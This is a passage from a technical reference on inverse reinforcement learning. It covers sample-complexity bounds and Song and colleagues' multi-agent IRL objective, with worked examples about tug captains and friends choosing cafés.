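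The $1/n$ learning rate from the previous section requires that no such direction exists, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_*$ of $H$ at the best weights $\theta_*$ is positive. It also requires independent trajectories, bounded features and bounded weights. Write $n$ now for the number of trajectories, $d$ for the number of features and $B$ for the bound on a trajectory's feature totals. Once $n$ is large enough, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

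$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^{\top}H(\hat\theta-\theta_*) \le C\left(\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_*\,n^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The "effective dimension" $d_*$ equals $\beta d$ if transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert. Otherwise it can be as large as $B^2/\lambda_*$. The number of trajectories needed before the bound applies grows as $\lambda_*$ or β shrinks. Unlike earlier results on recovering the weights, the theorem does not require the expert to visit every state with some minimum frequency.

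Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do much better in the deterministic case. Even if we already know the weights approximately, any estimator has an error of order $\beta d/n$ at least half the time for some expert nearby. With random transitions, there may be a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

Because the matrix $H$ appears on the left, the guarantee is weak for weights that hardly affect behaviour. For a single choice between two actions with β = 1, $H$ is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.16 for the 80/20 expert and 0.0099 for an expert who chooses 99/1. After the same number of choices, the typical error in the reward difference is about four times as large for the 99/1 expert.

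If $H$ is zero in some direction, the analysis still applies to the other directions. In the end-state example, the estimated sum of the two weights approaches ln 4 as recordings accumulate, but more recordings don't reduce the uncertainty about their difference.

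## Extending the objective to several agents

When several experts act at once, each expert's best action depends on what the others do. We therefore need a replacement for the optimal policy before we can compare an expert with the alternatives.

### Markov games, best responses and Nash equilibria

A Markov game is an MDP with $N$ agents. At every step the agents all see the state $s$, and each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ without seeing the others' choices. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_N)$ determines the probability $T(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ of each next state and each agent's reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. The agents' rewards may be identical, opposite, or anything in between. We write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the other agents' policies. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action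 probabilities.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two tugs are towing a barge. While the barge is at sea, each captain can pull or idle. If both pull, the barge is in port at the next step and stays there. Otherwise it remains at sea. Pulling reduces a captain's reward by 0.2, each captain receives a reward of 1 for every step the barge spends in port, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

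If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP, because the others' behaviour is part of the environment. A best response is an optimal policy in that MDP. When the other captain always pulls, the best response is to pull, which is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. When the other captain never pulls, the best response is to idle, because pulling loses 0.2 a step.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, each a best response to the others:

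$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[r_i] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[r_i] \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \hat\pi_i.$$

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, cite the classical result that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. The tug game has three such equilibria.

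| Chance that each captain pulls | Value to each captain | Value of pulling once, then returning to the policy | Value of idling once, then returning | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | No |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0% | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | Yes |

### Why "the optimal policy" loses its meaning

All optimal policies in an MDP have the same value, but in the tug game, captains who respond perfectly to each other may earn 0.8 each or nothing. To predict what the captains will do, we need to know both the rewards and which equilibrium they are playing.

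For a single agent, an entropy term resolves ties between optimal policies, but this relies on the set of optimal policies being convex. If two policies are optimal in an MDP, so is any average of them, because it only mixes equally good actions. With several agents, an average of equilibria may not be an equilibrium. For the two captains, "both always pull" and "both always idle" are equilibria. Halfway between them, each captain pulls half the time, and either could raise their value from 0.24 to 0.40 by always pulling. Song and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the set of Nash equilibria is not always convex, so they have to assume that the solution is unique, which can be proved in the single-agent case.

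The difficulty comes from requiring the agents to randomise independently. If both captains could see the same coin toss, they could agree to pull when it lands heads and idle when it lands tails, and neither would want to break the agreement. Such an agreement is a correlated equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe correlated equilibrium as the more general concept and Nash equilibrium as the case where the agents' actions are independent in each state.

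Inferring rewards from an equilibrium is also harder than inferring them from an optimal policy. Constant payoffs are still a trivial solution because they make every set of policies an equilibrium, as *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that other solutions can be just as misleading. In their example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and we observe both hunting stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, each hunter does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. We learn nothing about either hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare.

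The true game might be one of coordination, in which both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. But the observation also fits rewards that make stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and even rewards that create two new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. In the published version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game in which a group can learn an equilibrium for the inferred rewards that is far from an equilibrium for the true ones. Under the true rewards, one agent could gain an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ by changing its policy alone, which is the largest order possible when rewards are bounded.

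### Nash equilibrium as a minimisation problem

To build an objective for several experts, Song and colleagues first write the equilibrium condition as an optimisation problem. Let $v_i(s)$ be a guess at the value of state $s$ to agent $i$. The guess implies a value for each of the agent's actions:

$$q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

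We then choose the policies and the guesses together:

$$\min_{\pi,v}\; f_r(\pi,v) = \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_s\Big(v_i(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i}[q_i(s,a_i)]\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s)\ge q_i(s,a_i)\quad\text{for all } i, s, a_i.$$

Under the constraints, no action is worth more than $v_i(s)$, so every term of the sum is at least zero. A term equals zero only if the agent's chosen actions are all worth exactly $v_i(s)$, which makes them the best available. The policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if some $v$ satisfies the constraints and gives $f_r = 0$. Song and colleagues take this theorem from *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Prasad and Bhatnagar, 2015). Its equilibrium condition is slightly stricter than the definition above, because it requires best responses from every state, not just on average from the start.

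The constraints are essential. Prasad and Bhatnagar show that, without them, any policies can reach $f_r = 0$ if we set $v$ to the policies' true values. For captains who each pull half the time, that means $v = 0.24$ at sea. But pulling is then worth 0.36, which violates a constraint. The smallest $v$ that satisfies the constraints is 0.40, which gives $f_r = 0.1$ for each captain, or 0.2 in total.

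The minimum also bounds how far the policies are from equilibrium. If $f_r = c$ and the constraints hold, no agent can gain more than $c/(1-\gamma)$ by changing only its own policy. For the two captains, this limit is 0.4 and the actual gain is 0.16.

Solving the problem is difficult even when the rewards are known. With two agents, the objective is cubic in the unknowns and the constraints are quadratic. Prasad and Bhatnagar found that the feasible region is generally non-convex, and gradient methods can stop at local minima that are not equilibria. For two agents exploring a 4 by 4 grid with two objects, the problem had 9,632 variables and 16,676 inequality constraints. An inverse method that had to solve it again for every candidate reward would be very slow.

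### From one changed action to a changed policy

The single-agent objective compares the total reward of two complete policies, while each constraint above tests only one changed action followed by a return to the old policy. Song and colleagues connect the two by letting the agent deviate for more steps before it returns to the old policy.

Let $\hat v_i(s)$ be the true value of state $s$ to agent $i$ when everyone follows π. Suppose agent $i$ starts in state $s_0$, follows some other plan for $t+1$ steps and then returns to $\pi_i$, while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$ throughout. Let $Q_i^{(t)}$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward from the start. By Theorem 3 of their paper, π is a Nash equilibrium if and only if $Q_i^{(t)} \le \hat v_i(s_0)$ for every agent $i$, every such plan, every $t$ and every starting state $s_0$.

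If π is an equilibrium, no temporary change can help an agent, because otherwise the agent could gain by deviating alone. Conversely, a plan that changes only the first action and then draws its later actions from $\pi_i$ is worth exactly $q_i(s_0,a_i)$, so if no plan helps, the original one-step constraints hold and π is an equilibrium.

In the tug game, suppose that both captains pull half the time and one considers always pulling at first.

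| Steps of always pulling before returning to 50% | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.3975 |
| Forever | 0.40 |

As the change lasts longer, the comparison approaches the one we want, between keeping the old policy and replacing it completely.

The theorem above is a slightly corrected form of the one Song and colleagues printed. Theirs fixes the sequence of states that the agent passes through, which makes it false when outcomes are random. The version above averages over the states each plan may lead to, as their proof does. For example, in the equilibrium where each captain pulls 20% of the time, the sequence "pull, then arrive in port" is worth 0.8, well above the equilibrium value of 0. The captain still can't gain by deviating, because pulling leads to port only when the other captain also pulls.

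### A Lagrangian and a choice of multipliers

As in the derivation from feature matching, we can replace the constraints with prices. If we set $v$ to the policies' true values, $f_r$ is zero for any π, so the only terms left are those for the constraints:

$$L^{(t+1)}(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{\tau_i}\lambda(\tau_i)\Big(Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i) - \hat v_i(s_0)\Big), \qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a sequence of states and agent $i$'s own actions, and $\lambda(\tau_i)$ is the multiplier for that sequence. The bracketed term is how much the agent gains by following that sequence instead of keeping to $\pi$.

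In a full solution, the multipliers would come out of the optimisation. Song and colleagues choose them by hand instead. Take two sets of policies, π* and π. Let $\lambda_\pi(\tau_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ produces $\tau_i$ by following $\pi_i$ while all the others follow $\pi^*_{-i}$. Theorem 4 then gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}L^{(t+1)}(\pi^*,\lambda_\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}}[r_i] - \sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_i].$$

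To see why, we weight each sequence by its probability and sum. The first part of the bracket becomes the expected reward of an agent who follows $\pi_i$ for roughly the first $t$ steps and $\pi_i^*$ afterwards. Since rewards are bounded and discounted, the steps after the switch count for less as $t$ grows. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 carries less than 1% of the total weight. In the limit, only the expected reward from following $\pi_i$ forever remains. The second part averages $\hat v_i(s_0)$ over the starting states, which gives the expected reward under π*. The multipliers use the true transition probabilities, so sequences with lucky transitions are not overweighted, and the error in Theorem 3 does not affect this argument.

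If two captains each pull half the time and the alternative is "always pull", the formula gives a gain of 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 for each, or 0.32 in total. If π* is the experts' policy, negating this expression gives the margin by which the experts beat the alternatives, as in the single-agent objective.

Theorem 4 motivates the multi-agent objective, but other multipliers would give other objectives. For example, we could count only one-step changes, give some agents more weight than others, or consider only the agent with the most to gain. Song and colleagues describe their choice as a relaxation of the original problem.

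The derivation also does not produce the entropy term. The original problem includes one, but the Lagrangian omits it, and the definition of the objective adds it back by analogy with the single-agent case.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, extended maximum entropy methods to several agents by combining maximum entropy with regret, the amount an agent could have gained by acting differently. Their method did exceptionally well in experiments after observing only 0.1% of a game. Yu and colleagues' extension replaced Nash equilibrium, which does not account for an expert's mistakes, with a concept in which agents take turns making noisy best responses.

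### The multi-agent objective

Song and colleagues define multi-agent IRL as

$$\mathrm{MAIRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\max_{\mathbf r}\;\Big\{\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i] - B(\mathbf r) - \psi(\mathbf r)\Big\},$$

$$B(\mathbf r) = \max_\pi\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}[r_i] + \beta H_i(\pi_i)\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf r = (r_1,\dots,r_N)$ contains one reward function for each agent, and $\pi_{E_{-i}}$ is the behaviour of all the experts except $i$. The inner maximum $B(\mathbf r)$ is the highest total of reward and entropy that alternative policies can reach. With $N = 1$ and β = 1, the objective reduces to the single-agent one, a result the paper includes as a corollary. The entropy $H_i(\pi_i)$ measures only the randomness of agent $i$'s own actions, but it also depends on the other experts because they influence which states the agent visits.

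The subscript $\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}$ is the most important part of the formula. We compare each expert's policy with alternatives while all the other agents keep their expert policies. The inner maximum therefore never includes a change by two agents at once.

Song and colleagues' objective is suitable for equilibria because it compares each agent's policy with alternatives while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Suppose that the two captains always idle, and set β = 0 for simplicity. Under their true rewards they earn nothing, although they would earn 0.8 each if both pulled. An objective that compared idling with the best joint policy would count the total shortfall of 1.6 against the true rewards. In Song and colleagues' objective, each captain's alternative is to pull while the other idles, which is no better than idling. The shortfall is therefore zero, and the true rewards remain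 a valid explanation.

### N separate problems

In the inner maximum, the term for agent $i$ depends on $\pi_i$ and on no other part of π. The maximum of the sum is therefore the sum of $N$ separate maxima. If the regulariser is also separable, meaning that $\psi(\mathbf r) = \sum_i\psi_i(r_i)$, the whole problem splits into one problem for each agent:

$$\max_{r_i}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i] - B_i(r_i) - \psi_i(r_i)\Big\}, \qquad B_i(r_i) = \max_{\pi_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}[r_i] + \beta H_i(\pi_i)\Big).$$

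A prior that connects the agents' rewards prevents the split. For example, we might require all the agents to share one reward, or two agents to have opposite rewards.

Each separate problem is single-agent IRL in the MDP that we get by fixing the other experts. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the induced MDP. Its transitions and rewards are averages over what the others do:

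$$\bar T_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{E_{-i}}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,\mathbf a), \qquad \bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{E_{-i}}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

If one tug captain pulls half the time, then in the other captain's MDP, pulling brings the barge to port with probability 0.5. Each captain's MDP is stochastic because the partner randomises, even though the game's rules are deterministic. The choice of causal entropy over trajectory entropy therefore matters even in such games. Weighting whole trajectories by their reward would treat the partner's pulling as something the captain could choose.

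Fu and colleagues derived the same split differently, starting from Nash equilibrium and allowing a range of single-agent methods. In practice, the split avoids the need to compute an equilibrium. They tested it on Keep-Away, a game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to push it away. Under the learned policies, the most that either player could gain by changing its policy alone was 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the experts and 41.3 for random play. The figure for Song and colleagues' algorithm was 0.033, and Fu and colleagues judged the two methods roughly equivalent. However, the first player's average return was −6.5 under the learned policies and −3.8 for the experts, so two sets of policies can both be close to equilibrium and still produce quite different returns.

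The split requires the other experts' policies, which we usually have to estimate from recordings. Fu and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within $c$ of the true policy in every state, measured by total variation distance, the comparison of expected rewards changes by at most $2r_{\max}Nc/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. For two agents with $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $c = 0.01$, this bound is 4, while the largest possible total reward is 10. This is a worst case, but it shows how small errors in the estimated policies can accumulate over a long game.

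### Which policies come out

For a single expert, Ho and Ermon described the result of inferring a reward and then optimising it without mentioning the reward. Song and colleagues' Theorem 6 is the corresponding result for several experts. With a separable, convex ψ,

$$\mathrm{MARL}\big(\mathrm{MAIRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big) = \arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(-\beta H_i(\pi_i) + \psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}\big)\Big),$$

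where MARL returns the equilibrium policies for the inferred rewards, and $\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}$ is the occupancy measure when agent $i$ follows $\pi_i$ among the other experts. (The subtraction is again in the order that suits rewards.) Each learner stays as random as possible while behaving, in the company of the other experts, much as its own expert would.

The proof applies Ho and Ermon's proposition to each of the $N$ separate problems and then combines the answers. Combining them requires the strong assumption that MARL has exactly one solution for every reward the inference could return. The proof also works with soft-optimal responses, although Song and colleagues define MARL through exact Nash equilibria.

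The proof also assumes that each agent's policy equals its expert's, $\pi_{E_i}$. This holds when ψ = 0 and the fit is exact. But a penalty on large rewards makes a learner's policy differ from its expert's, as it did for the 80/20 expert whose fitted policy was 71/29. Each learner's policy is then a response to the other experts, not to the other learners. If the rewards depend on what the others do, these policies need not form an equilibrium when the learners play together.

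### Two friends and two cafés

A one-shot game shows what we can and cannot learn from the objective. Two friends each choose between café A and café B without knowing the other's choice. Friend 1 chooses A 80% of the time and friend 2 chooses it 60% of the time. Let β = 1 and ψ = 0. The calculations are original to this reference.

For friend 1, we fix friend 2 at 60% and look for rewards that make an 80/20 split soft-optimal. As before, the odds of 4 to 1 mean that A must be worth ln 4 ≈ 1.386 more than B. But this is now a difference between averages over friend 2's choices. Let $d_A$ be what friend 1 gains by choosing A over B when friend 2 is at A, and $d_B$ the same gain when friend 2 is at B. The only condition is

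$$0.6\,d_A + 0.4\,d_B = \ln 4.$$

One solution is that friend 1 likes café A, which is worth 1.386 whatever friend 2 does. In another, friend 1 doesn't care which café it is but wants company. If being in the same place is worth $m$, then A is worth $0.6m$ and B is worth $0.4m$, so $0.2m = 1.386$ and $m$ is about 6.93. Friend 1 may also like café A and prefer to be alone.

The objective gives all three explanations the same score, −0.50. For the company explanation, the expert's expected reward is 6.93 × 0.56 = 3.88 and the best total of reward and entropy is 4.38. For the café explanation, they are 1.11 and 1.61. Now suppose friend 2 starts going to A only 20% of the time, and friend 1 adjusts.

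| What friend 1 values | Goes to A when friend 2 does so 60% of the time | Goes to A when friend 2 does so 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Café A, worth 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
| Company, worth 6.93 | 80% | 1.5% |
| Café A, worth 1.786, and being alone, worth 2 | 80% | 95% |

More recordings of the original pair would not help us choose between these predictions. The ambiguity is separate from potential shaping and would remain even if we knew every value $v(s)$. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an expert's policy gives information only about the reward averaged over the partner's actions. Fu and colleagues describe the same limitation by saying that we learn only one row of the payoff table, or a weighted average of rows.

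With $n$ states, $k$ actions for the agent and $m$ joint actions for the others, the agent's reward consists of $nkm$ unknown numbers, but its policy still gives only $n(k-1)$ equations. In the café game, friend 1's reward has four unknown numbers and the behaviour gives one equation. If ten friends chose between the two cafés, each friend's reward would have 1,024 unknown numbers, still with only one equation.

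We may not even be able to tell from the inferred rewards whether the friends are cooperating. Friend 2's odds of 3 to 2 require a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Suppose that both friends earn 1.386 when friend 1 is at A and another 0.405 when friend 2 is at A. They then share a single goal, and these rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly. The fit is equally good if friend 1 earns 1.386 for being at A and loses 0.405 when friend 2 is there, while friend 2's rewards are exactly the opposite. Similarly, Fu and colleagues report that their method can infer a cooperative game from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each wants the other to swerve.

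The café game also shows how the uniqueness assumption in Theorem 6 can fail. If both friends care only about company, it must be worth 6.93 to friend 1 and about 0.68 to friend 2. With those rewards, the friends' policies are soft-optimal against each other when they go to café A with probabilities 80% and 60%, respectively, but also with 20% and 40%, or 50% and 50%. The objective returns rewards that explain the experts' behavior, but solving the game again with these rewards could still lead to policies under which the friends usually go to café B.

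### Learning how an expert responds to others

One remedy is to observe friend 1 with different partners. Observing friend 1 with one partner who goes to café A 60% of the time and another who goes 20% of the time gives two equations, which determine $d_A$ and $d_B$. If friend 1 still goes to A 80% of the time with the second partner, friend 1 likes the café. If friend 1 almost stops going, friend 1 wants company. We still can't learn whether friend 1 is simply pleased when friend 2 enjoys café A, because friend 1's actions in this game don't affect that.

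Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a new partner changes the expert's induced MDP, so it can replace the second environment that single-agent identification needs. A new partner may also be easier to arrange than a new environment. However, their theorem assumes that the expert's averaged reward is the same with both partners, which excludes the friend who wants company, whose averaged reward changes with the partner.

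The alternative is to restrict the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are the sum of a term for the agent's own action and a term for the partner's, and give conditions under which such a reward is identifiable up to a constant. In the café game this assumption forces $d_A = d_B$, which gives the first row of the table even though there is no evidence that friend 1 is indifferent to company. *MA-UITD* (2026), which studies continuous social behaviour, assumes that each agent's reward depends on the state it arrives in. This suits the paper's aim of measuring how much animals or people value outcomes, and company can still affect the reward because being together is a feature of the state.

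A restriction is most convincing when it comes from the known rules of the game. In the auctions that Fu and colleagues use as an example, the rules specify how the other bids affect who wins and what the winner pays, so the only unknown is how much each bidder values the item. Under mild assumptions, equilibrium bids determine these valuations, and the inferred rewards can predict how a bidder will behave against new opponents.

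If no restriction of this kind is available, we can keep the whole set of rewards that fit. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this for entropy-regularised games, and limits the size of the reward's parameters so that the set is bounded. For friend 1, such a set would include rewards that give both the 80% and the 1.5% predictions, unless the limit excluded a reward of 6.93.

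## When the multi-agent objective reduces to the single-agent one

Song and colleagues state the link between their objective and the single-agent one as Corollary 5, which is Corollary 2.1 in the conference version:

$$N=1 \ \text{ and }\ \beta=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{MAIRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E).$$

Both sides are sets of rewards, so the equality means that a reward solves the multi-agent problem exactly when it solves the single-agent problem. The paper gives no proof, presumably because it takes only a few substitutions.

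### Substituting one expert and an entropy weight of 1

When $N = 1$, each sum over agents has a single term and the list of other experts, $\pi_{E_{-1}}$, is empty. Two quantities in the objective depend on that list. The expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\pi_{E_{-1}}}[r_1]$ becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, because only one policy is left to generate the trajectories. The entropy $H_1(\pi_1)$, which the other experts influence through the states that agent 1 visits, becomes the ordinary causal entropy $H(\pi)$. The objective is then

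$$\arg\max_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_\pi\big(\beta H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big) - \psi(r)\Big\}.$$

This is the IRL operator apart from the β in front of the entropy, and setting β = 1 completes the proof.

A multi-agent objective should at least reduce to the single-agent one when $N = 1$, but meeting this requirement gives little support to this objective over others that also meet it. For example, an objective could compare the experts with the best joint policy, allowing several agents to change at once, or give some agents more weight than others, provided that a lone agent had weight 1.

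The reduction also depends on conditions that the notation does not show. The regulariser $\psi$ must be the same in both objectives, so Ho and Ermon's regulariser $\psi(c)$ on costs becomes $\psi(-r)$ on rewards.

The two problems must also use the same discount factor. Suppose a captain steers for port 52% of the time and drifting has reward 0. If γ = 0.5, the other rewards satisfy $r_{\text{steer}} + r_{\text{port}} = 0.8$. If γ = 0.9, the same behaviour requires $r_{\text{steer}} + 9\,r_{\text{port}} = 6.6$, which rules out the true rewards, $r_{\text{steer}} = -0.2$ and $r_{\text{port}} = 1$. Both problems must also search the same class of rewards. If one allows any function of state and action and the other allows only weighted sums of features, they can return different answers for the same expert.

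### Other positive entropy weights

With one expert and a positive β other than 1, we can turn the problem into the standard one by measuring rewards in different units. Write $r = \beta r'$. Every term except the penalty then contains a factor of β, and dividing by β doesn't change which reward is best. What remains is

$$\arg\max_{r'}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r'] - \max_\pi\big(H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r']\big) - \frac{\psi(\beta r')}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

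This is the single-agent problem with the regulariser $\psi(\beta r')/\beta$, which is still convex. Multiplying its solution by $\beta$ solves the original problem.

If ψ is constant, the new regulariser is also constant, so only the units of the reward change. For the expert who takes the first of two actions 80% of the time, the reward difference is $\beta\ln 4$, which is about 1.386 at β = 1 and 0.139 at β = 0.1. In both cases, a soft-optimal agent with the same β takes the first action 80% of the time.

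With other regularisers, changing β can also change the policy. The table compares a constant ψ with the penalty $0.05\,r_1^2$ for the same expert, with $r_2 = 0$. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this reference.

| Entropy weight β | $r_1$, constant ψ | Policy | $r_1$, penalty $0.05\,r_1^2$ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 80/20 | 0.131 | 79/21 |
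| 1 | 1.386 | 80/20 | 0.90 | 71/29 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 80/20 | 2.40 | 56/44 |

If the expert is noisier, it takes larger rewards to explain the same behaviour, and a squared penalty discourages large rewards. In the rescaled problem, the penalty is $0.05\,\beta\,r_1'^2$, so raising β from 1 to 10 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the penalty by ten.

A limit on the size of the reward works similarly. Suppose $r_1$ must lie between −1 and 1. At β = 0.1, the limit has no effect because a reward of 0.139 is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour. At β = 1, the best allowed reward is 1, which gives a policy of 73/27, and at β = 10 the policy is about 52/48. Ho and Ermon instead keep the entropy weight at 1 and multiply every cost in the allowed class by a constant α, which is equivalent to dividing the entropy weight by α. As α goes to infinity, they recover the older apprenticeship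 objective, which has no entropy term.

For some regularisers, as for a constant one, the policy doesn't depend on β. One example is a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the reward, such as $\psi = c\,|r_1|$, because then $\psi(\beta r')/\beta = \psi(r')$. The same is true if the reward can be any weighted sum of some features, with no limit on the weights, because multiplying such a sum by β gives another one.

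We can also keep the policy the same by using the regulariser $\beta\,\psi(r/\beta)$ in the multi-agent problem. The rewards that solve this problem are then exactly β times those that solve the single-agent problem with ψ. Setting β = 1 therefore fixes the units of reward and the strength of the penalty, but any positive β gives the same kind of problem.

The learner must then use the same β as the inference. If we infer a difference of 1.386 at β = 1 but train the learner with an entropy weight of 0.1, the odds of the first action become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. With an entropy weight of 10, the policy is 53/47. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with an entropy term the scale has to suit the environment, and a poor choice can make performance much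 worse.

### An entropy weight of zero

The rescaling divides by β, so it fails at β = 0. There the score, without a regulariser, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

The objective is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal in the ordinary sense. Every reward that makes the expert optimal therefore maximizes the objective, including the zero reward, so this is the ill-posed problem of classical inverse reinforcement learning.

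If an expert takes every action with positive probability, the information its policy gives about the reward disappears as β goes to zero. Belomestny and colleagues write the rewards that fit such an expert as $\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ plus potential shaping. Only the first term depends on how often the expert takes each action, and it vanishes in the limit, leaving only rewards under which all policies are equally good.

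If the expert never takes some action, the set of solutions changes abruptly at β = 0. For example, no finite reward makes a soft-optimal captain steer every time, so if the expert captain always steers and ψ is constant, the problem has no solution for any positive β. At β = 0, half of all possible rewards are solutions.

A regulariser can select one of these solutions, but the selection may be useless. With any squared penalty on the rewards, the zero reward has the highest score at β = 0, because both the penalty and the expert's shortfall are zero. It is the unique solution whatever the expert data.

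In a different limit, β goes to zero while the reward stays the same. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, show that the soft-optimal policy then approaches the most random of the optimal policies. They also show that the lost reward shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. This is faster than earlier bounds, which shrank in proportion to β.

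The improvement is large for the single decision with rewards (1, 1, 0). At β = 0.1, the older bound allows a loss of 0.041, but the actual loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Halving β halves the bound and reduces the actual loss to about 10⁻⁹.

This limit describes what an agent with known rewards does as it becomes less random. In inference, we re-estimate the reward for each β, so the inferred reward shrinks with β and the policy for the 80/20 expert stays at 80/20. When β is exactly zero, the inferred rewards for the two actions are equal, and the most random optimal policy jumps to 50/50.

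### Agents who do not affect one another

For the objective to reduce to single-agent problems, it is not necessary that $N = 1$. Suppose that two ships sail in separate harbours. Each captain's actions move only that captain's ship, and each captain's reward depends only on the same ship and actions. With a separable regulariser, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{r_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{E_i}}[r_i] - \max_{\pi_i}\big(\beta H(\pi_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[r_i]\big) - \psi_i(r_i)\Big\},$$

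which is $N$ separate copies of the single-agent objective, each with entropy weight β. The other experts' policies have dropped out, as they did when $N = 1$.

The objective also splits into $N$ problems, one per agent, when the agents interact. In each problem, the other experts are part of the agent's environment. When the agents are in separate harbours, the other experts are still part of that environment but have no effect.

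The copies are exact only if we restrict each reward to the captain's own ship and actions. Suppose the first captain also receives a reward whenever the second captain reaches port, and the second captain ignores the first. The first captain can't change how often that happens, so the extra reward leaves the score the same. The multi-agent problem allows such rewards as solutions, but a single-agent problem about one harbour cannot express them.

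*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds a related difficulty when agents do interact. The paper separates what an agent wants for itself from the weight it gives to what others want. Observing agents in different groups can help recover each agent's own reward, but some ambiguity can remain for an agent who cares about others, because the others' rewards are also unknown.

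The case is even simpler when the second agent is a bystander with only one action in every state. It has only one possible policy, so its expected reward is already the best it can get and its entropy is zero. It therefore contributes nothing to the score, whatever its reward is. The first agent's problem is ordinary single-agent IRL, and without a regulariser any reward fits the bystander.

### A team with one shared reward

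Giving all the agents the same reward does not make the multi-agent objective equivalent to that of a single agent who chooses everybody's actions, even in a game with one decision. Song and colleagues suggest a similar equivalence for a version of their algorithm for fully cooperative agents. They write that one could argue it corresponds to the single-agent method, with reinforcement learning operating on a joint policy.

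Two friends each choose between café A and café B without seeing the other's choice. They share a reward of $m$ if they meet and 0 otherwise. We observe that each friend goes to each café half the time, independently of the other, so they meet half the time. The table gives the scores of different values of $m$ at β = 1, without a penalty.

| Shared reward $m$ for meeting | Score, one agent choosing for both | Score, two agents with a shared reward |
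|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 1.386 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| 5 | −3.20 | −1.39 |

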